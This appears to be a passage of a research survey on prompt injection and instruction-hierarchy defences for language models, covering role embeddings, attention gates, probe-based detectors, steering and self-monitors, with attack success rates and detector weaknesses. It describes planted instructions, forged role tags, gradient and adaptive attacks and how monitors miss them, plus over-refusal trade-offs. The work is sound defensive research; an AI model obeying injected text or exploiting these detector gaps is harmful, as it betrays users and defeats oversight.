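OpenAI's newer training set, described by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, comes with a formula for the hierarchy. The roles are ranked system, developer, user, tool. Let C_i be the set of responses that role i's instructions allow, and let B_0 be all possible responses. Then, going down the ranking,

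B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in French, the allowed responses are those in French that don't reveal the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no response satisfies both instructions, so the formula drops the user's. Taken literally, it would also drop the request for French if the user asked for "the PIN, in French", because it treats everything a role asks for as one set. More seriously, the formula accepts planted instructions that conflict with nothing. If the user wants a summary of a web page and the page contains an instruction to end with a link to a shop, one response can do both. A rule about conflicts therefore needs a separate rule about which text is only data.

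Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning. An attacker model wrote the lower-ranked message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it, and a short program graded the responses. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test but only from 88% to 91% on a public one, and it stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer messages. Human attackers, who could keep refining their attempts, succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. The model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

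A model can easily score well in such training by refusing everything suspicious, so the researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without those requests, robustness was slightly higher (95.7%), but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gets its training data from a different kind of conflict, between two text-processing instructions. It runs each instruction as a program to produce a response that follows it.

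### What models learn instead of roles

A model can pass such tests without learning to use the tags. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on that of Wallace and colleagues. They then gave it system prompts containing restrictions and added a sentence telling it to ignore those restrictions, either in the system message or in the user message. A developer is entitled to lift a restriction, so a model that tracks roles should refuse less often when the sentence is in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. For the original model, the rates were 100% and 74%. Training had apparently taught the model to react to the sentence wherever it appeared.

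To find out what models use in place of roles, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be either an instruction or data, then tested it on attacks, which it had never seen in training. One shortcut the model used was the type of task. It obeyed a user who asked for a grammar check because that kind of task had appeared in system messages during training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the model's resistance to one set of system prompt extraction attacks from 33% to 96%.

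The retrained model then relied on another shortcut, closeness to the start of the text. When general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the key instruction, the model's success rate against one attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Inserting empty tokens, or just changing the tokens' position numbers, also weakened the instruction. This agrees with the finding that early text in gpt-oss-20b registers as system text regardless of its tags.

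Wang and colleagues used position numbers to separate the system message from the user's message. If the last system token has position k, they number the first user token k + 1 + d, where d is a fixed gap. In their illustration, the system message ends at position 8, so with a gap of 512 the user's message starts at 521 instead of 9. Tokens keep their order within each message. With the original training data, the gap raised resistance to the extraction attacks from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma-2-9B. It helped less against attempts to make the model grant access, where resistance rose from 33% to 37% in Llama and from 37% to 50% in Gemma. In Llama, it slightly lowered resistance to another set of attacks, from 90% to 85%. Accuracy on ordinary password checks barely fell.

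The position gap adds no parameters, and every layer can respond to it because Llama uses position in every layer's attention. But the gap doesn't reliably mark the source of text, since two tokens in a long user message can also be more than 512 positions apart.

### Labels on the input tokens

Tags mark only the edges of a message, and attention has to carry the role to the tokens in between. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, instead labelled every token. Their method, ISE, adds a learned vector to the token's usual embedding:

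e = E_token[x] + E_segment[h]

Here x is the token and h is its source: system, user, data or the model's own output. Suppose the token "Delete" has the two-number embedding (3, 1). If only tags mark the source, "Delete" enters the network as (3, 1) whether it comes from the user or from an email. If the learned vector for data is (0.5, −0.5), adding it means that "Delete" in an email enters as (3.5, 0.5).

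The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, once with the plain examples and once with injections added to some of them. The test attacks were meant to make the model write "hacked". AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Training data | Role signal | Attack success, standard attacks | Attack success, new attacks | AlpacaEval |
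|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Special tags | 49.4% | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| Plain | ISE | 33.7% | 38.9% | 72.1% |
| With injections | Special tags | 0.8% | 17.1% | 72.3% |
| With injections | ISE | 0.2% | 9.7% | 73.8% |

Training on injections reduced attack success much more than ISE did. ISE helped most against attacks that give a fake answer to the original request and then make a new request, lowering their success from 92.8% to 59.6% with plain training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers limited protection against adaptive attacks, which an attacker tunes to the particular model.

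Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, replaced the added vector with a rotation. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the network takes the embedding's numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The embedding of "delete" is still (3, 1) in an instruction, but in an email it is rotated 90 degrees to (−1, 3). The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to learn, and it preserves the lengths of data embeddings and the angles between them. Fine-tuning then trains the rest of the network to use the rotated vectors.

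The researchers fine-tuned six base models on a version of Alpaca with no attacks. They then placed a small extra instruction either in the instruction part of a prompt or in the data. The separation score is the share of these instructions that a model ignored in the data, among those it followed in the instruction part. In Qwen3-8B, the score was 45.3% with tags, 34.7% with ISE and 71.4% with the rotation. The rotation's gain over tags ranged from 12.3 points in Llama-2-7B to 44.1 in Mistral-7B.

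A model's score can also rise because it follows fewer instructions. If it follows the extra instruction with probability p in either place, independently, the score is 1 − p, even though the model doesn't distinguish between the two places. In Mistral-7B, the share of properly placed instructions that the model followed fell from 45.0% with tags to 25.3% with ASIDE, which by this simple calculation would add about 20 points to the score. This effect can't explain the result in Qwen3-8B, which followed more instructions with ASIDE (66.3%) than with tags (58.9%).

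ASIDE also lowered the average success rate of injections hidden in ordinary text from 14.7% to 4.9%, and of those hidden in code from 15.3% to 8.8%. It made no difference on average in a test of rule-following against direct attacks by the user.

Zverev and colleagues found almost no benefit from ISE. With Llama-2-13B and plain Alpaca training, standard attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time with ISE and 45.3% with tags. Wu and colleagues had measured a fall of nearly 16 points with the same base model and kind of training data. One difference is that Zverev's team gave their tagged models a system prompt explaining which part was instructions and which was data. The effect of a learned input vector clearly depends on the setup.

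### What remains of an input label in later layers

Zverev and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with eight rotation angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees. The separation score rose with the angle to a maximum of 71.4% at 90 degrees, then fell. The two versions of a token are furthest apart at 180 degrees, so distance alone can't explain this result. A possible reason is that at 180 degrees one version is the negative of the other, so anything that responds to a feature of the instruction version also responds, with the opposite sign, to the data version. At 90 degrees, a layer can respond to one version without responding to the other. The test covers only one model.

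They also trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. Half the prompts had a real instruction in the data, so the probe couldn't rely on wording alone. With tags, the two became easy to separate only after several layers. With ISE and ASIDE, the probe was 100% accurate at the start of the network. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about the tagged model's level with ISE but stayed highest with ASIDE.

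To see whether training had undone the changes, they compared each model with the tagged one at the last token. For ASIDE, the cosine similarity started near 0, as expected for a vector rotated by 90 degrees, rose to 0.8 at layer 8, and fell to about 0.7 by the end. For ISE, it exceeded 0.9 at layer 9. Comparing a second tagged model from another training run would have shown how much of the remaining difference is due to ordinary variation between training runs.

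These results show only what is readable, but the researchers also edited the input of the trained ASIDE model. When they embedded the planted instruction as an instruction, without changing the words or the model's weights, the model obeyed it almost twice as often. The rotation therefore influences the answer, even though it is applied only once, before the first layer.

### Role vectors in every layer

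Tags, ISE and ASIDE all enter at the bottom of the network, so differences between them can't be due to the depth at which the signal enters. In an earlier paper than their study of hierarchy failures, Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, added a role vector in every layer. Their method is called AIR:

x′_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]

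Here x_{ij} is the vector of token i as it enters layer j, k_i is the token's privilege level, and S_j is a table of learned vectors for that layer. A final table applies after the last layer, so "Delete" would receive five additions in a four-layer network. If each addition were (0.5, −0.5) and the layers made no other changes to the vector, it would end as (5.5, −1.5), compared with (3.5, 0.5) under ISE.

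In this comparison, the researchers trained three base models on Alpaca and then on a version of it with injections, varying only the role signal. They used two methods for the last step: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer a good answer to a bad one. Simple handwritten attacks almost never worked on any of these models, so the table gives the success rate of a stronger attack, which uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes it print "hacked!".

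| Model and training | Tags | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

AIR had the lowest rate in all six rows, and the next-best method's rate was between 1.4 and 9.3 times as high. The lower end is given as 1.6 in the paper's summary, but that doesn't match the last row, where AIR's advantage is only 1.2 percentage points, or two or three of the 208 test cases. AIR mostly preserved the quality of ordinary answers. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning, where the win rate fell by 4.2%.

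The training method mattered about as much as the role signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, 13.0% of attacks succeeded against tags with DPO and 11.3% against AIR with supervised fine-tuning, even though the attack ran for 200 steps on the DPO models and only 50 on the others.

### Is the gain due to depth?

The results are good evidence that AIR is a better design than ISE for these models and this attack. They are weaker evidence that the signal has to enter in later layers, because AIR differs from ISE in three other ways.

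For Llama-3.1-8B, ISE needs three vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 12,288 in all, while AIR needs 33 times as many, about 0.4 million. That is only 0.005% of the model, and supervised fine-tuning changed all the other weights too, so the extra parameters are unlikely to be the main reason the two methods' results differ.

AIR also adds its signal to the residual stream 33 times, which can make the signal much stronger than a single addition would. Strength seems to matter. Kariyappa and Suh found that their usual small starting values gave poor robustness in Qwen, whose internal vectors are much larger than Llama's, and that values five times as large helped. They made the same change to ISE in Qwen but didn't test whether an even stronger input vector would match AIR.

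Finally, each layer has its own vector, so training can fit the signal to what that layer computes. This fitting might be the main advantage of adding the signal at depth, or it might just make training easier. Adding the same vector at every layer would keep the repetition but remove the extra parameters and the fitting. Adding a vector at only one layer, and trying each layer in turn, would test depth directly. Without such experiments, we know that repeated role vectors help, but not at which layers they matter.

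Research on attention makes the parameter explanation even less likely. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, left the model's weights alone and trained only a set of gates, which control how much each attention head can read from trusted and untrusted text. If a head's usual score for token j is s_j, its attention becomes proportional to

exp(s_j) × σ(g)

where σ(g) is a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the head and on the sources of the two tokens. Suppose a head gives the user's request a weight of 1 and an email a weight of 4, so the email gets 80% of its attention. A gate of 0.1 on untrusted text lowers the email's weight to 0.4 and its share to 29%. Other heads can stay open, so the model can still read the email. This resembles the attention boost of Guardieiro and colleagues, but here the adjustment depends on the source and differs from head to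 head.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the gates have 46,080 parameters. SecAlign, the comparison method, relies on tags and trains 349 million parameters on similar data with the same objective. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train attacker models to write injections. The best attacker succeeded 99% of the time against the original Llama, 82% with SecAlign and 1% with the gates. For gpt-oss-20b, the corresponding rates were 97%, 85% and 10%.

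These low rates partly reflect how hard the attackers were to train. The attacker trained directly on the gated gpt-oss-20b rarely succeeded, so it had little to learn from. The 10% rate came from an attacker trained on the SecAlign version. An attack with full access to the gated model's internals could still break the model, but it needed about three times as much computation to succeed in half the cases.

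The gates act in every layer, so this result also fits the view that a role signal works better when it is available throughout the network. It doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the gates control attention directly instead of adding a label for the network to use. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) combine the two approaches in *Origin Is All You Need*. They add a learned source vector of adjustable strength at the input, and a source-dependent term to the attention scores in every layer. The strongest term reduces the assistant's attention to outside content. They report attack success near zero on four datasets, but that result is for the whole combination after two rounds of fine-tuning.

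Shilov and colleagues also found side effects that shorter tests had missed. On difficult exam questions preceded by five worked examples, Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.3% unmodified, 54.8% with the gates and 16.1% with SecAlign. A version of gpt-oss-20b with ASIDE's rotation completed only 10% of its AgentDojo tasks because it had trouble producing usable tool calls. The original ASIDE tests used single exchanges without tools.

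### A correct label is not enough

All these designs depend on the surrounding software to label the text. An email client can mark the user's request as an instruction and every email as data, and nothing an attacker writes in an email will change its label. This is an advantage over tags in the text, which an attacker can imitate. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which forged role tags in tool outputs raised attack success from 5.18% to 32.05%.

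The software can get the label wrong, however. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* also cites a study by Kaya and colleagues of 17 chatbot plugins, together used on more than 10,000 websites. Eight failed to protect the conversation history from tampering, which made injections three to eight times as successful. If software accepts a forged history and labels it as the system's or the assistant's text, a network trained to rely on labels will treat the forgery as genuine. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement for this reason. A user can also paste an email into a message, which puts untrusted text inside a message from a trusted source.

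A correct source label doesn't determine whether the model should follow a piece of text, because a user may want an agent to act on outside content, such as the installation instructions on a web page. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by training their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing or using tools, and they listed this as something to refine. Shilov and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the outside content is meant only as data. In other cases, the model has to interpret what the user authorised, which a fixed vector for "tool" doesn't encode.

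ISE, ASIDE and AIR make the source of text available to later layers, but they do not force those layers to treat data as data. How the layers use the source still depends on training. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented when instructions and data share one embedding space and nothing enforces their separation.

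### Attacks on deployed models

Commercial models now resist most familiar injections, but adaptive attackers still sometimes succeed. Shilov and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, which is older than the GPT-6 models, on 100 attack goals in simulated agent tasks. Fixed attacks from the benchmark never succeeded. Attackers trained on other models succeeded 1% to 6% of the time, while one trained against GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded 36% of the time. The same training method had earlier reached success rates of up to 92% against models in the GPT-5 series and 77% against Claude Sonnet 4. These figures come from different experiments, so the fall to 36% isn't a precise measure of progress.

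The best commercial models are also substantially more robust than leading open-weight ones under comparable attacks, according to research cited by Shilov and colleagues. But a high score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee safety on another. GPT-5.4, for example, had very different results on IH-Benchmark and in Edelman and colleagues' tests.

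## Detecting and correcting prompt injection from internal signals

Developers who can't retrain a model can still check its internal vectors for signs of an injection while it runs. Researchers have built several such detectors and usually report an AUROC for each, but the scores don't all measure the same ability. A detector may predict whether the text contains an injection, whether the model treats it as an instruction, or whether the model obeys it. A detector can be excellent at spotting an injection and still predict poorly whether the model will obey it. Some defences built on these signals stop most attacks, although much of the protection comes from reminding the model to be careful, which requires no knowledge of its layers.

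### What each detector reads

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked at where the last token of the prompt directs its attention. In certain heads, an injection drew attention away from the original instruction and towards the injected one, which they called the distraction effect. To find these heads, they took 30 random sentences, added a simple injection to each, and kept a head if

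μ_normal − μ_attack > 4 × (σ_normal + σ_attack)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the published code actually uses the instruction's share of the attention:

focus = A(instruction) / [A(instruction) + A(external text)]

A head's focus is its attention to the instruction divided by its total attention to the instruction and the data. The detector averages focus over the selected heads, and a low average suggests an attack. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the instruction and 10% to an email, for a focus of 0.75. If an injection in the email reverses those shares, the focus falls to 0.25. A head is selected if this gap exceeds four times the sum of the standard deviations for normal and injected prompts. If both standard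 deviations are 0.05, the threshold is 0.4, so this head qualifies with a gap of 0.5.

TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2025, takes the model's vector before and after the model reads the external text, subtracts the first from the second, and classifies the difference with logistic regression. Because of the causal mask, the second vector has to come from a later token. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that this comparison holds the conversation fixed. An ordinary probe does not, so it could score well by recognising the kind of conversation in which its training attacks occurred.

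PIShield, another detector from 2025, is an ordinary probe that reads the vector at the final prompt token, in whichever layer best separates clean prompts from injected ones. Dong and colleagues' exposure probe also reads the last token before the model starts to write. It is trained to detect whether the latest tool output contained an injection, regardless of what the model did next. Role probes read the external text itself and score how much it resembles text from a more privileged role.

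### Five detectors on the same prompts

The October 2026 study *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compared four of these methods, but not TaskTracker, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. It added a detector based on Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which translates internal vectors into words the model might be about to use. The detector looks for concepts such as "injection" and "fraud". Because it relies partly on the first 20 tokens of the answer, it can't stop an answer before it starts.

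Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. Every prompt had the same system message and a user message with a trusted task followed by external content, so detectors couldn't identify attacks by their layout. Another language model judged whether each response did what the attacker wanted, and counted 800 successful attacks against Qwen and 569 against Gemma. None of the detectors was trained on these outcomes.

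| Detector | Where it reads | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: unsuccessful attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | last prompt token, 19 heads in Qwen, 12 in Gemma | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | last prompt token, layer 18 in Qwen, 10 in Gemma | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | external text, layer 20 in Qwen, 16 in Gemma | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
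| Jacobian lens | external text and start of the answer | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | last prompt token, layer 24 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Every AUROC in the table compares attacks with harmless prompts. The role probe's 0.822 means that a random successful attack had a higher system score than a random harmless prompt 82.2% of the time. For unsuccessful attacks, the figure was 63.1%. The corresponding AUROCs for Gemma are 0.802 and 0.757. All four numbers therefore measure how well the probe detects an injection, not how well it would separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones.

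That third comparison doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose every harmless prompt scores 5 and every successful attack scores 6, so the AUROC between them is 1.0. Unsuccessful attacks would have an AUROC of 0.5 against harmless prompts if they all scored 5, or if half scored 7 and half scored 4. The detector would separate successful from unsuccessful attacks perfectly in the first case, but do no better than chance in the second.

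The average scores suggest that some detectors track whether an attack succeeds. In Qwen, Attention Tracker averaged 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for unsuccessful ones, while PIShield averaged 0.594 and 0.856. The researchers' explanation is that PIShield and the Jacobian lens pick up the model's recognition of an attack, whereas the other methods pick up signals closer to the formation of the response. For example, a blatant order to reveal the system prompt is easy for the model to recognise and refuse.

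This explanation fits Attention Tracker better than it fits the exposure probe. PIShield and the exposure probe were both trained on labels for whether an injection was present, and both read the last token before the answer, yet PIShield did better on unsuccessful attacks and the exposure probe did better on successful ones. This could be because they read different layers or because they had different training data, since the exposure probe was trained on AgentDojo runs. The wording of the attacks may matter too. Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, 234 were failed attacks rewritten with the same recipe, and a detector could respond to what they had in common. But only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen were rewritten this way, and each detector did better on the same kind of attack as it had with Gemma, so the recipe can't explain the whole pattern.

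A detector's overall score also depends on how many of the attacks succeed. Attention Tracker and PIShield both scored 0.79 over all 2,000 attacks on Qwen, 40% of which succeeded. If only 10% had succeeded, and each detector's scores on successful and failed attacks had stayed the same, Attention Tracker would have scored 0.72 and PIShield 0.87.

### Predicting whether the model will obey

To test whether a signal predicts obedience, researchers have to compare successful attacks with unsuccessful ones. Qin, Zhu and colleagues did this in a 2026 study called BASIS, which *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* summarises. Their probe for the presence of an injection had an AUROC of 1.000 across six models, but the same score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.707. A probe trained on the outcomes reached 0.953, so information about whether an attack would succeed was available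 before the models began to write, though the presence probe captured it poorly.

Whether a model will obey an injected instruction can be harder to predict than whether it has been exposed to one, even with probes trained on attack success. In Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues' exposure probes had AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976, compared with 0.825 to 0.891 for their attack-success probes.

The remaining target is whether the model treats a passage as an instruction. This has no direct label, so researchers can't calculate an AUROC for it in the same way. Role probes are meant to measure it, but researchers have to judge them by whether an attack was present or by its outcome. Yu and colleagues' probes for source role come closest, but their labels record whether the user had authorised the command, which may not match how the model treated it.

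### Attention in longer agent tasks

Hung and colleagues found their heads with short synthetic sentences and reported that the same heads worked on other data. Kawasaki and Lee tested this in five models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used deepset, a collection of short prompts, and three benchmarks closer to the work of agents. They also tried a variant, AttnDA, which uses every head and weights it by

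w = (μ_attack − μ_normal) / (σ²_attack + σ²_normal)

apart from a small correction for stability. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models, first with heads or weights from synthetic data and then with ones from the benchmark's own training examples.

| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, own data | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
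| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The synthetic heads worked well on short prompts but hardly transferred to AgentDojo, where tool outputs are long and structured. Choosing new heads on AgentDojo didn't help much. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of their attention during an AgentDojo attack, the reverse of the distraction effect. Attention Tracker discards such heads, but AttnDA can use them. AttnDA still needed training examples from AgentDojo, because versions trained on other benchmarks scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on it.

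The focus scores show whether a threshold carries over between datasets, which these AUROCs can't show directly because an AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. In Llama-3-8B, harmless deepset prompts clearly had higher scores than attacks. On AgentDojo the two groups largely overlapped, so no threshold would have worked well, even one chosen using AgentDojo itself.

The AgentDojo sample had only 51 prompts, and the 95% interval for AttnDA's 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00. Even so, the contrast with Attention Tracker's good results in Qwen and Gemma is large. The prompts in that comparison were short and marked exactly where the external content began, and the method may depend on those conditions. Recording attention also raised peak memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens, though Kawasaki and Lee think storing only the last token's attention would reduce this.

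The exposure probes transferred better between agent benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B probe trained on AgentDojo reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, without retraining. It also worked on transcripts from other models about as well as those models' own probes did, so a small open model might be able to monitor a closed one. The best layer ranged from layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to layer 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. Dong and colleagues picked these layers by their scores on the test data, which slightly inflates the scores, but neighbouring layers usually carried the signal too.

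Attackers who adapt to a defence can weaken detectors of this kind, although the exposure probes stayed accurate in Dong and colleagues' two adaptive tests.

### Probes that trigger protective reasoning

Detecting an injection only helps if something acts on the warning. The simplest response is to block the text, but then a false alarm ends a legitimate task. Dong and colleagues instead wanted the model to continue more carefully. In 47.0% of the 634 turns where the probe detected an injection in Qwen3-8B, the model recognised the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it never mentioned the risk.

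When the probe's estimated probability exceeds 0.5, their defence, AGRI, starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injections. AGRI then stays active for the next three turns. They tested it on the eight hardest combinations of attack, task and system prompt, and also measured usefulness on ordinary tasks. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the share of ordinary tasks completed.

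| Model | No defence | Reminder in every tool output | Protective reasoning every turn | Protective reasoning when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |

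The protection comes from the reasoning, since attacks succeed about equally often with and without the probe. The probe makes the model more useful by not intervening when nothing seems wrong. In Qwen3.5-27B, a plain reminder did almost as well on both protection and usefulness. An even simpler fix worked in Gemma-4-31B, where an extra instruction in the system prompt reduced attack success from 6.9% to zero with no loss of usefulness. The case for reading internal vectors is therefore strongest in models that don't respond well to reminders.

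### Steering when an attack is detected

Other defences edit the model's internal vectors. *ICON* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that injections leave signs of "over-focusing" inside the model. A probe detects these signs, and the defence then applies a correction so that the legitimate task can continue.

In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had already combined a detector with steering to stop injections in images, video and audio. They trained a probe at every layer to distinguish following the user from following the attacker, then used the probe's weights as a steering direction. Steering had a clear effect in layers 8 to 18. Strong enough steering stopped the model from correctly answering the attacker's instruction, but the model then answered the user less accurately than it would have without an attack. ARGUS therefore looks for a direction that reduces accuracy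 less, adjusts the strength to the input, steers only when a detector fires, and checks the answer afterwards. All the test attacks were instructions to print random strings, so it is unclear how well the method handles attacks that call for an action.

The ARGUS probes recognise with near-perfect accuracy whether an answer already in the text is the user's or the attacker's, but this doesn't show that they can foresee a hijacking. Lu and colleagues created the training examples by appending either the user's correct answer or the attacker's to the same prompt, then read the vector at the last token.

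Russinovich compared several defences on the same 180 AgentDojo cases. The table shows his results for gpt-oss-20b. Usefulness is the defended model's performance on ordinary tasks as a percentage of the undefended model's. PromptGuard-2 and PIGuard are separate classifiers that filter text before the model acts on it. CounterSteer, his own defence, has no detector and steers on every tool output.

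| Defence | Attack success rate | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |
| Protective reasoning with a probe | 6.2% | 78.0% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% |

The filter that stopped nearly every attack also blocked much of the legitimate work. Protective reasoning kept 78.0% of the model's usefulness in Russinovich's test, compared with about 95% in Dong and colleagues' test of gpt-oss-20b, where the model completed 66.8% of tasks instead of 70.6%. The gap may come from the different tasks or from Russinovich's version of the method, which he rebuilt from its description. In Qwen3-30B, his version reduced attack success from 48.9% to 10.0% with no loss of usefulness.

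### Turning up the system prompt at the output

A developer can also strengthen the system prompt without reading or editing any layer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, run the model twice for each new token, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then combine the output scores z:

z = z_system + α (z_system − z_default)

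Suppose the system prompt restricts the model to medicine and the user asks about physics. With that prompt, a word that begins a refusal scores 2 and a word that begins an answer scores 3, so the model answers. With the default prompt, the same words score 0 and 4. At α = 1, the refusal's score becomes 2 + 2 = 4 and the answer's becomes 3 − 1 = 2, so the model refuses. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) had already used this kind of contrast to strengthen particular rules by omitting only those rules from the second prompt.

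The method improved instruction following in all five models at α = 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of formatting and length rules followed under strict scoring rose from 71.8% to 80.3%, then dropped to 76.7% at α = 2. Refusals of off-topic questions rose from 17.9% to 60.6% at α = 1 and 80.7% at α = 2, but acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 98.9% to 72.5% and then 43.9%. One passage of the paper describes acceptance as stable, which is inconsistent with these figures.

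Replacing the default prompt with one that tells the model to answer everything gave a more precise contrast. With this contrast at α = 2, Llama accepted 97.1% of on-topic questions and refused 55.3% of off-topic ones. But it refused only 3.5% of disguised off-topic questions, compared with 30.4% under the default contrast.

The researchers didn't test prompt injection. An injected command is in the prompt for both runs, so if it raises a word's score equally in both, the rise cancels in the difference but remains in the first term, z_system. The method can strengthen the system prompt's influence without weakening the injection's. It also roughly doubles the computation.

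### Asking the model to check itself

Kariyappa and Suh built two defences on their finding that a model can often spot a conflict between instructions when asked, even if it would otherwise have followed the wrong one. Their input monitor runs alongside the main response, using a second copy of the conversation to ask the model whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If the model finds a conflict, the software discards the response so far, inserts a warning and starts again. Their output monitor has the model check a complete draft and rewrite it if it breaks a higher-ranked instruction. This can catch cases where the model reasons correctly but breaks the rule anyway.

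On conflicts over format and wording, the output monitor reduced failures by 81% to 99% in Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It was less effective on safety rules, and Claude's monitor often accepted refusals that quoted the phrase the model was supposed to protect. On AgentDojo, both monitors reduced attack success in Gemma from 3.69% to zero without making the agent less useful, though the low starting rate left little room for improvement. For requests with no conflict, the input monitor increased median response time by 17% and the output monitor by 48%.

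The input monitor reduced the success of adaptive attacks by 56% in Gemma and 45% in GPT-5.3, and the output monitor reduced it by 49% and 30%. The output monitor missed most of the attacks that succeeded against it. The input monitor detected almost all of the attacks that succeeded against it, but the model obeyed the attacker even after the warning.

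## What can be inferred by comparing studies

The layer numbers reported so far don't combine into a single account of where an instruction takes hold. In Llama-3.1-8B, results for conflicts between system and user instructions range from layer 10 to layer 26 of 32. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in what researchers measured, and very little from how they number the layers. The numbers are also a poor guide to where a defence should act.

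### The depth results side by side

The table lists the main results that come with a layer number. Relative depth is the stated layer divided by the number of layers.

| Study | Model (layers) | Instruction | Token | Measurement | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who is In Charge?* | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | system–user conflict | last prompt token | outcome probe levels off | 10–12 | 0.31–0.38 |
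| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | system–user conflict | while writing | steering changes the winner | 12 | 0.38 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | request for a tool | last prompt token | whole-vector patch starts to work | 14–16 | 0.44–0.50 |
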